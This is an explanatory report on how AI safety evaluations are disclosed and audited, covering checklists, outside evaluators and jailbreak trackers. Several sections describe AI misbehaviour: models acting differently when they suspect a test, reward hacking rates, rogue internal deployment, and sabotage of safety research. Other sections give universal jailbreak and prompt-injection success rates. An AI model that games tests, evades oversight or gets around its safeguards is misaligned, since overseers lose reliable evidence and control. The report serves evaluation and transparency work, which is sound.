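### Disclosures since October 2025

The best-known energy figures are older than this. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. UNU's *A Data-Driven Look at AI's Growing Environmental Footprint* points out that OpenAI didn't explain how it calculated its figures. Google published its own figure that August, with a detailed method.

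By March 2026, Anthropic had published no figure for energy use per query, and no public filing reported its emissions, according to Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint* (2026). In February, Anthropic had promised to cover increases in electricity prices caused by demand from its data centres. The pledge may protect nearby households from higher bills, but it doesn't show how much electricity Claude uses. Willison, writing about the pledge, complained that the major AI companies still refused to quantify their energy use fully. He considered Mistral's 2025 report the best data so far, though it didn't separate energy for training from energy for use.

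Little had changed by August 2026. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* found that the figures customers need, such as a particular model's energy use per token, mostly didn't exist for the most advanced systems. Companies that do publish figures tend to give an average for a typical prompt across all their computers. Customers can't use that average to compare a short chat with an agent that calls a model 50 times to finish one task.

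Vladimirova and colleagues contrast OpenAI's GPT-5 report, which mentions a result on the BBQ bias benchmark, with Google's model card for the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which focuses on safety and review processes. The map by Reuel and colleagues ends too early to show whether the improvement in privacy reporting in the third quarter of 2025 lasted.

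## Does a published result tell readers enough to use it?

Most published results leave out something readers need to interpret them. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its earlier model o1. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they have to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in virus experiments.

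Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use this case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to show how much a score depends on the method. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But OpenAI didn't explain in its report that the easier version might not distinguish the two models.

To use a score, readers need to know which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its full ability. They also need to know how well people do on the same test and what score would have caused concern. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from an international group of government AI institutes called the AAIMES Network, also asks evaluators to explain the purpose of the test, disclose conflicts of interest and state how uncertain the score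 is.

Uncertainty matters most when a test is short. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. One of Anthropic's tests of bioweapons knowledge for Claude Opus 4 had 33 questions, so the margin at a similar percentage score would be about 13 points.

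### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned this kind of advice into a 28-item checklist for reporting question-based tests of chemical and biological ability. They drafted it with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns half a point for an item if it gives the minimum information and a full point if it gives more. Some items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 usually apply to one test.

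Three items connect the test to a danger. First, the report should state which ability the test measures and which threat that ability matters for, including the type of attacker. Second, it should explain what score, if any, would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For a full point, it should also state whether the developer chose that score before running the test. Third, it should include a sample question and answer, with dangerous details removed if necessary, and say whether the sample is typical.

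The next nine items cover the questions and the grading:

- The report should give the number of questions and, if the testers used only part of a longer test, explain how they chose that part.
- It should describe the answer format and scoring, and point out any departure from the method the test's designers recommend.
- It should explain who wrote the answer key and how anyone checked it.
- If people graded the answers, three items ask who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed.
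- If an AI model graded the answers, three other items ask which model it was, what instructions it had and whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts or another grader. Automated graders sometimes favour models from their own family.

Three items cover the model as it was tested. The report should identify the version tested and, if the developer released a different one, estimate how much the two versions differ in ability. It should list the safeguards that were on and describe any attempt to get around them. It should also describe the elicitation, including the prompts, the tools the model could use and, for a full point, the limits on its time or computation.

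Another three items cover the scores. The report should give an average, a maximum or another statistic that suits the test, along with the uncertainty and the number of runs. It should also give results under different conditions or say that the developer didn't test any. In an invented example from the standard, a model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions and 52.6% with supporting software. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets more computation and only the best of five attempts counts. Another example treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. By that rule, only the first two results would count as such evidence.

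Five items deal with comparisons. If people took the same test, the report should explain who they were, how they scored, and how much time, help and incentive they had. Experts who rush through a test for little pay will score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If nobody took the test, the report should explain why and offer another comparison.

If a developer compares a model only with earlier models, each new model can look acceptable beside the last while the overall level of risk keeps rising. Google's comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro on manipulation has this weakness.

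The last five items apply to the report as a whole. The developer should state its conclusion about the risk and connect it to the evidence. It should explain what results would have changed that conclusion and predict how much better the model might do within three to six months as people find new ways to use it. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the prediction should cover one to two years. The report should also state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which has sometimes been only hours or days, and whether there were notable uncertainties or disagreements about what the results meant.

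Only information in the report itself counts. If a developer uses a public test and leaves out the human scores, it loses credit even though readers could find them in the original paper. A low mark therefore shows that the report is hard to use on its own, but the missing information may still be public.

### What three reports left out in 2025

Reed and two colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests separately, and all three settled any disagreements. The companies had a chance to object.

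No report came close to meeting every item. Google met at most 5 of 19 applicable items for any one test, even counting items it only partly met. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for one with long written answers.

However, 16 of the 23 items were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met. A competitor had therefore already shown that these items could be published. For example, Google gave clearly labelled margins of error for its virology scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the same test.

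Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. They note that the human virology score comes from the harder version of the test, while Gemini took the easier one. That comparison makes the model look better than it should. Still, readers of the original report had little reason to suspect that the model was near expert level.

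None of the reports met the remaining seven items. These included three that matter a good deal to readers:

- **Sample questions.** Anthropic described its 33 bioweapons questions only in general terms, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Developers may worry about helping attackers or about the questions ending up in training data, but OpenAI had published a partly blacked-out question in 2024.
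- **Elicitation in detail.** Many reports gave basic information about prompts and tools, but none gave enough for readers to judge whether a better effort would have raised the score.
- **What would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't explain what combination of results would have led it to assign a higher level of risk.

Better elicitation reporting may be the hardest of these to get. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that developers share in-depth methods only within trusted networks. STREAM allows developers to leave sensitive details out of the public report if an independent party has seen them and states its findings in that report.

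Reed and colleagues deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports of their time, so the average developer probably did worse. The comparison is also more than a year old, and their impression was that reports had become more detailed over time. Readers would need to check whether a current report still omits the same seven items.

### An audit of about 102,000 results

STREAM is for readers of a single report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks public results in bulk, whether or not they concern safety. The June 2026 audit covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from leaderboards, common testing software and direct contributions.

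| What the audit measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack a basic setting needed to repeat the test | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| Documentation found for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups of results on the same metric from several organisations that differ by more than the audit's 5% threshold | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |

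For an ordinary test, the basic settings are the maximum length of the model's answer and its "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary. The length limit was missing for 95.6% of combinations and the temperature for 93.9%. A score reported without these settings isn't necessarily wrong, but someone who repeats the test and gets a different score can't tell whether the settings explain the difference.

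For tests of agents, the audit also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits, and found neither for any result. These details matter more for agents, because an agent allowed 200 steps may finish a task that it would fail with 20.

Outsiders did somewhat better than developers. In 180 cases where both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

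The 10.7% figure equals three of the 28 fields the audit looked for, such as the benchmark's purpose, known limits and scoring rules. The figure probably makes documentation look worse than it is, because the software takes much of this information from automatically generated summaries and had matching summaries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the rest, it could have missed information that the designers had published in a paper. A reader using the collected results would still have to find that paper.

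The last two rows show why relying on a single source is a problem. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the threshold in about half the cases. Some of these differences could be chance, because the audit uses the same threshold for short and long tests. Others come from different settings. Nearly every pair has only one published score, so readers can't notice either problem.

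As with the coverage maps, a complete record doesn't mean the tests were good. The audit's documentation score measures "adequacy not rigor", and McCaslin and colleagues give a similar warning about STREAM.

### Why results are needed before and after safeguards

A model can score well on safety because it lacks dangerous knowledge or because it has that knowledge but refuses to share it. A reader who has only one result can't tell which. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that companies should test every model both with and without its safeguards.

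Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models released in 2024. They estimated each model's chemistry knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that an attacker might make, and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests it helped with |
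|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o if readers see only how much it knows, and as safe as Claude and Gemini if they see only how often it refuses. Readers with both results can see that o1's safety depends on its safeguards, so its developer should worry most about people stealing the model or training the refusals out of it. For GPT-4o, the first priority would be to make it refuse more often.

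The next step also depends on how much dangerous knowledge is acceptable. If the limit were 60% correct answers, Bowen and colleagues would want stronger safeguards on GPT-4o before any release. If it were 80%, all four models might be suitable for release, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a warning about its successors. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account by the same researchers, calls such limits arbitrary and the study a proof of concept.

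Another weakness is that the researchers couldn't get versions of these models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge on the public versions. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice questions, so this was a reasonable substitute, but it gives only a lower limit on what they knew. The study also used only 39 requests, so the margin of error is about 16 points for GPT-4o and 10 for the others. GPT-4o clearly helped more often, but the sample is too small to rank the other three.

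A good capability result is probably enough on its own for deciding whether to release a model today. If the model can't help build a weapon, it doesn't matter whether it refuses, provided the testers tried hard enough to find its full ability. A good refusal result is weaker support for release because people keep finding new jailbreaks. It isn't enough for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can train the refusals away. Bowen and colleagues add that a developer needs both results to plan ahead, because refusals that protect nobody this year may be essential for the next model.

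Removing safeguards can also affect a model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version of o1 with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. Training the second version never to refuse may have made it slightly less capable. A reader who sees only that version's result might therefore mistake it for an upper limit on the model's ability.

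### Models that recognise a test

Even a full report can mislead if the model suspected a test, a problem called evaluation awareness. It matters most for propensity evaluations.

*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that give advice about robots or control them, checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. Among hazardous tasks where that reasoning was visible, it found such signs in 19% of single-reply episodes and 6% of those where the model controlled a robot step by step. Most of the episodes with signs of suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't.

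If suspicion caused that difference, its effect on the published score would depend on how often the model suspected a test. If it did in one episode out of five, its overall unsafe rate would be 36%, close to the true 39%. If it did in four out of five, the rate would be 27%, and readers would seriously underestimate the danger.

The cause is uncertain, however, because an obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful without the suspicion causing the care. *SayDo* found the same pattern in all three open-weight models but no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model noted that refusing might be the "correct" response in a simulated test, then decided that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it.

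A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Anthropic recreated a cybersecurity incident involving Claude Mythos 5 in a simulation and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic called concerning. In every case, they acted only after stating that their environment was simulated. They might have held back if they had believed the systems were real, or they might use the same justification to attack real systems. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world, and readers should be too. Adding a fixed safety margin to the published rate wouldn't help, because nobody knows whether the rate on real systems is higher or lower.

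A report that finds no suspicion of being tested isn't very reassuring either. *SayDo* found none in Claude Fable 5.2, but only summaries of that model's reasoning were available, and GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely to support a conclusion. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do it. In its tests, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research.

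Testers can try to make their scenarios more convincing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added ways to do this to a tool that automatically generates conversations to test how models behave. Readers can check whether a report explains how the testers looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, how often they found them, and whether the model behaved differently when it was suspicious. Without that information, a low rate of bad behaviour is weak evidence about a model good at recognising tests.

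### Tests that stop after one prompt

Refusal tests often stop after a single request. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that such tests can miss how models behave in longer conversations, according to the newspaper Business Standard.

In one of the paper's examples, a user says they want to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of the user's questions seems harmless, but together they show that the user is planning a romance scam. A model could refuse to write a scam when asked directly and still help with every step of this one. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

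Under that grading rule, a model with a 2% chance of failing on each reply will fail about 33% of 20-reply conversations, if the replies are independent. So a model that fails 33% of long conversations may be no worse than one that fails 2% of single prompts. Readers need to know how long the conversations were to compare the two rates.

Some evidence suggests that attackers succeed more often over several turns. Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models succeeded two to ten times as often as single-prompt attacks.

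Longer interactions don't always weaken a model's refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents. Across eight models, refusal rates differed by about six percentage points on average. Four models refused more often in the multi-turn version, and the other four refused less often. The two versions used different prompts and tools, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

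These findings may be compatible, since a model that uses tools to carry out a harmful task isn't necessarily facing a user who rephrases the request after each refusal. If so, a single-prompt score might be a fair guide to how a model responds to a plainly harmful task, but a poor guide to how well it resists a persistent user.

A high refusal rate can also be misleading in a short test. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on refusals, but it would fail a person in distress who needs a kind reply and directions to human help. Likewise, a model that won't explain how to defend a computer network would fail someone trying to protect theirs. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. If a report gives only the refusal rate, readers can't tell whether the model recognises dangerous requests or refuses anything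 on a sensitive subject.

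## How much do outside evaluators add to what developers report?

Outside evaluators add comparisons of several companies' models on the same test and, occasionally, findings about models that only a company's own staff can use. Developers rarely publish either. Evaluators' access depends on whether the developer cooperates. Those who work with a developer can test a model before its release and without its safeguards, but the developer decides how long they get and often reviews what they write. Those who test the public version can publish what they like, but they have only the access a customer has.

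### Testing with the developer's help

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded the terms on which eight developers let outsiders test their flagship models, using company documents and survey answers. It found nothing for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The other five differed widely:

| Model | Outside testers | Longest access | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | not stated | early versions of the model | by testers, after company review |
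| GPT-5 | nine named organisations | 2 to 3 weeks | no filters or refusal training | mostly by testers, after company review |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unnamed | 3 to 5 weeks | no filters | Google's staff wrote the reports |
| Grok 4 | unnamed | over 5 weeks | no filters or refusal training | by testers, after company review |
| GLM-4.6 | CAICT, a Chinese state institute | not stated | no filters or refusal training | by testers after release, without approval |

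OpenAI's outside testers covered different risks. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested biology, and Apollo Research looked for deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested cyber, biological and chemical abilities as well as safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, tested automated AI research, sabotage and "rogue replication". METR's tests are especially useful for a coverage map because developers publish little about whether a model could copy itself and keep running.

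Google turned off the filters around Gemini, but the model given to testers had apparently still been trained to refuse some requests, so the testers may have underestimated its abilities.

Giving outside evaluators long access to a model doesn't guarantee that the public learns anything. xAI gave its testers more time than OpenAI did but didn't name them, while METR had at most three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 and published its full report.

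The table gives the longest period any tester got, and some get far less. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra in five business days and reduced the scope of its work, but then received only four. AEF-1, a standard for outside testing that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

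A four-day test can still uncover a danger, but it is weak evidence that none exists.

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that the Code doesn't explain what this means in practice, and it proposes a set of access levels. It acknowledges that testers with deep access could leak trade secrets, though it considers this unlikely, and that helping them takes up the developer's staff time. These are stronger reasons to limit how deeply outsiders can look than to give a tester four days instead of 20.

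Between March and June 2026, METR had more access than most outside evaluators, including to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. This is evidence about internal use, which developers' published tests mostly miss.

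Government institutes don't always publish results that readers can match to a model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts the best performance so far in several fields and reports, for example, that models began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025. That helps readers judge how fast abilities are growing, but they can't use a trend line to fill in a particular model's cell in a coverage map.

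### Four trackers of public models

Outsiders can test a public model without asking anyone, but they risk lawsuits and suspended accounts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions proposals for "safe-harbour" agreements, which would protect good-faith testers from both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who discover a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the developer.

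Four projects compare several companies' public models:

| Tracker | Who runs it | Models | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, December 2026 | Gray Swan, a startup | open and closed models from at least seven developers | 17 benchmarks, including cheating on tasks, prompt injection and ideological bias | tests of models working as agents |
| AI Security Leaderboard, July 2026 | FAR.AI, a nonprofit | four flagships | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber misuse | the same jailbreaks against each model |
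| Systemic Risk Index, 2026 | EuroSafeAI, with university researchers | 18, from nine developers | the four EU risks, using 19 benchmarks | rewritten questions and simulated workplaces |
| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring, from late 2025 | Concordia AI, a social enterprise | models from 15 developers | cyber, biology, chemistry and loss of control | public benchmarks, combined into risk scores |

Trackers can fill gaps that developers leave. Concordia AI's platform, for example, includes StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test that only OpenAI had reported among the seven flagship developers in Stanford HAI's table. An outside evaluator can run such a test on every developer's models and score them the same way.

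### What the jailbreak and agent tests found

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. On each model, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas.

They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that an attacker using random search would spend about $58 to find one for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, the estimate was more than $14,000.

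FAR.AI's launch page, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the Grok result. It describes the $58 attack as working in every area tested, but the technical report counts attacks that work in at least one area. The experts' combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, so xAI seems to have fixed that weakness while leaving the other areas about as exposed or more so.

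FAR.AI says that finding no successful attacks doesn't prove a model is secure. If none of $n$ random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 attacks. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 might work. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

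FAR.AI's leaderboard covers radiological and nuclear misuse, for which only Google had published tests of its flagship model. But FAR.AI tested safeguards, so its results show how easily an attacker can get an answer and don't measure how much that answer would help in building a weapon.

Gray Swan's tracker covers agent behaviour, including "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica, summarising a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each of the 25 scenarios accounts for four percentage points, so a single scenario could explain the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the gap between either of them and Google.

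Google did much better on prompt injection. Attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases, the lowest rate reported. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, 94.3%. If that figure also allows 15 independent attempts, a success rate of only about 17% per attempt would produce it. The tracker also found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

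### The Systemic Risk Index

Emmerson and colleagues took 1,188 questions from public benchmarks and gave the models five new versions of each. Three changed the wording, tone or framing, and a fourth asked the model to reconsider its answer. The fifth placed the request in a simulated workplace, with invented documents and pressure to finish a task. They left the original wording out of the score because models may have seen the public questions in training.

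The index has two ways of adding up the results. The average uses all the new versions, while the worst-case score uses only the model's lowest result on each question. All 18 models scored lower on the second measure, by 14 to 37 points. A higher score means safer behaviour:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 | 18.4 |
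| Grok 4.5 | 77.4 | 59.3 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 | 29.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash have almost the same average score, but Llama's worst-case score is 13 points lower. A customer who looked only at averages would miss that difference. The worst case is the better guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request, while the average is more useful for judging how a model responds to users who ask once.

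Some of the fall comes from requiring safe answers to all five versions of a question. If a model answered 88% of all versions safely and its failures were scattered at random, it would answer all five safely only 53% of the time, since $0.88^5 \approx 0.53$. Claude Sonnet 5 also averages about 88%, but its worst-case score is 73, so its failures must cluster on the same questions. Its 15-point fall is therefore fairly small for this method.

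In one published example, Llama 4 Maverick refused a one-line request to create an AI for spreading propaganda against feminist movements. It helped in the workplace version, where its standing instructions described it as a propaganda system "without external compliance or ethical constraints". The result is useful, but it doesn't separate the effect of a realistic setting from that of an instruction to ignore ethics.

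Rewriting can also change what a question tests. A reviewer compared 96 new versions with the originals and judged that 83% still concerned the same harm, but only eight of the 16 manipulation versions with new wording or tone did. Manipulation is the risk on which seven of the nine developers score lowest in the paper's view of the dashboard. The index therefore adds results on a risk that developers seldom report, but these are its least reliable results.

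Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the answers that had no fixed key. They may have favoured their own developers' models, since the five models with the highest averages all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Emmerson and colleagues compared the grades with those of two people on about 95 answers and found that the AI graders agreed with the people almost as well as the people agreed with each other. This makes a large bias unlikely, but a small one could remain because they report agreement by risk and not by developer.

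Only 10 of the 21 volunteers said they understood what a score does not represent, and the researchers didn't test whether those 10 were right. Answers were also mixed on whether users could recognise missing evidence, which is a problem for anyone using the index to find gaps.

Different trackers can also give opposite impressions of the same company. In the paper's view of the dashboard, xAI scores 71 for cyber offence and OpenAI 68. FAR.AI found a cyber jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $24, but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The index averages several models per company and mostly tests reworded requests, while FAR.AI tried to break individual models' protections. A model may well refuse a reworded request but comply when jailbroken.

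### Which blanks remain

The trackers help most with developers that publish little. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 sheets list no risk tests by DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, but the index has results for seven of their models. Its scores also let readers compare those models with Claude and GPT, which developers' own reports rarely allow. Nearly every public benchmark score comes from only one party, so a second measurement is useful even for a well-known model.

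Outside evaluators can't test a model that only its developer can use. Refusals also make it hard to measure a closed model's full ability. Multiple-choice questions like those of Bowen and colleagues avoid this problem for basic knowledge, but not for a task such as planning an attack. Outsiders can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so they could test DeepSeek's or Alibaba's open models more deeply than they can test Claude, without waiting for the developer to help.

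Hazardous biology remains hard to test even with access to the model. A good test may need secret questions, virologists to judge the answers, or a laboratory trial with volunteers. None of the four trackers measures how much a model helps a novice do physical lab work, so that testing is left to specialists such as SecureBio, in whatever time the developer allows them.

Outside testers also tend to choose well-known models. FAR.AI covered four flagships. The index covers 18 models, but only five come from Chinese developers, compared with the 857 releases that SemiAnalysis counted. Testing costs money, and results for obscure models attract few readers. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, had the largest fall in the index, so the models that testers skip may be among the easiest to misuse.

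There is also a partial gap in public evaluations of agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition run by Gray Swan in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 models, and every model was vulnerable to some of them. This is strong evidence that the weakness is general, but it doesn't show how well a particular company's browser or email product limits the damage from a successful attack.

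### Who pays, and who controls publication

Many assessments that companies call "external" are partly internal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on earlier audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto bad results. This can also happen in AI testing. OpenAI had the final say over which parts of outside reports appeared in GPT-5's system card, and Google paid its testers and had its own staff rate the severity of the testers' findings.

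Publication rights matter more to readers than payment does. If a developer can block reports, the published ones will tend to be reassuring, even when every tester is honest. GLM-4.6 had the best publication terms, since Z.ai said outsiders could publish after release without its approval.

Evaluators who take no money from a developer can still depend on it. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses AI products for free. It shares a building with some of the companies' staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. METR said that it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their staff and that it controls its own research methods. It has also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

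The organisations that run the public trackers also have ties to developers. Gray Swan and FAR.AI were both among the outside testers of GPT-5, and OpenAI's models do very well on both of their trackers. This could reflect favouritism, but it could also be that OpenAI fixed problems the outside testers found. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, which suggests that the partnership didn't bias the results in Nvidia's favour.

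Concordia AI also works with developers, and wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) with staff from Z.ai. On its launch page, FAR.AI describes itself as an independent nonprofit but doesn't name a funder for the leaderboard. EuroSafeAI publishes its code and results, so sceptics can rerun the tests regardless of who paid for them.

Some overlap between evaluators and AI companies is hard to avoid. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has evaluated AI for the British government, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. That is a fair reply to the complaint about personal ties, which evaluators can disclose and manage, but not to the complaint about deadlines.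 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should mandate outside evaluations.

Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, agreed that transparency is "quite poor" but considers evaluations among the best evidence available about a model's safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, is cautious about generalizing from tests to other settings. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on tasks, they aren't pursuing goals beyond the task.

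### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" outside evaluators, giving them access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators had never seen a developer's live internal systems. Without that access, they can test a copy of a model but can't easily check whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved while writing the company's code.

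Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture, which already had an agreement to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in business. An evaluator with a stake in selling a product has a reason to avoid bad news about it. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that didn't mention the conflict of interest. NPR also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was interested in a similar arrangement.

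At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a voluntary promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. This promise covers more companies but is weaker, since it doesn't require them to give the auditor the same access as an employee.

By November, there was a dispute over what the embedded evaluators could publish. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe these tensions as a threat to the evaluators' independence. They also cite doubts that evaluators will have enough time and information to produce strong findings, and worry that embedding them in the company will make testing on the developer's terms seem normal.

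Embedding outside evaluators within developers could fill the gap on internal use better than any public tracker can. The evaluators would need the right to publish unfavourable findings about a named system and to say what they weren't allowed to examine. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to the version and setting assessed, and require a new review after an update. Grok's jailbreak results changed between 4.3 and 4.5, so a finding about one version could mislead users of the next.

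## How can the next evaluation be chosen?

Always testing whatever has the emptiest column in a coverage map can waste money and leave worse dangers unchecked. How empty a column looks depends partly on how researchers define it. Radiological and nuclear weapons have almost no published results when they get their own column, but the gap disappears if researchers merge them with biology. Evaluators following this rule would then choose a different test, although the risks are the same.

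Results can also be missing for different reasons. If a developer ran a test and kept the result private, an outsider who repeats it spends effort finding out what the developer already knows. If no usable test exists, running a poor one fills the gap without providing useful information. Another test in an area with many published results may also matter more than the first test of a minor harm. Biology, for example, has many published results, but none of the nine leading developers reported an uplift study for its current flagship model.

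The lack of a good test for a risk is a reason to test it, because people usually learn more from the first good test than from the fifth. But the choice also depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, how well the test works and whether anyone would act on the result. Of the five main ways to choose, only the last takes all of this into account.

### Following the thresholds in safety frameworks

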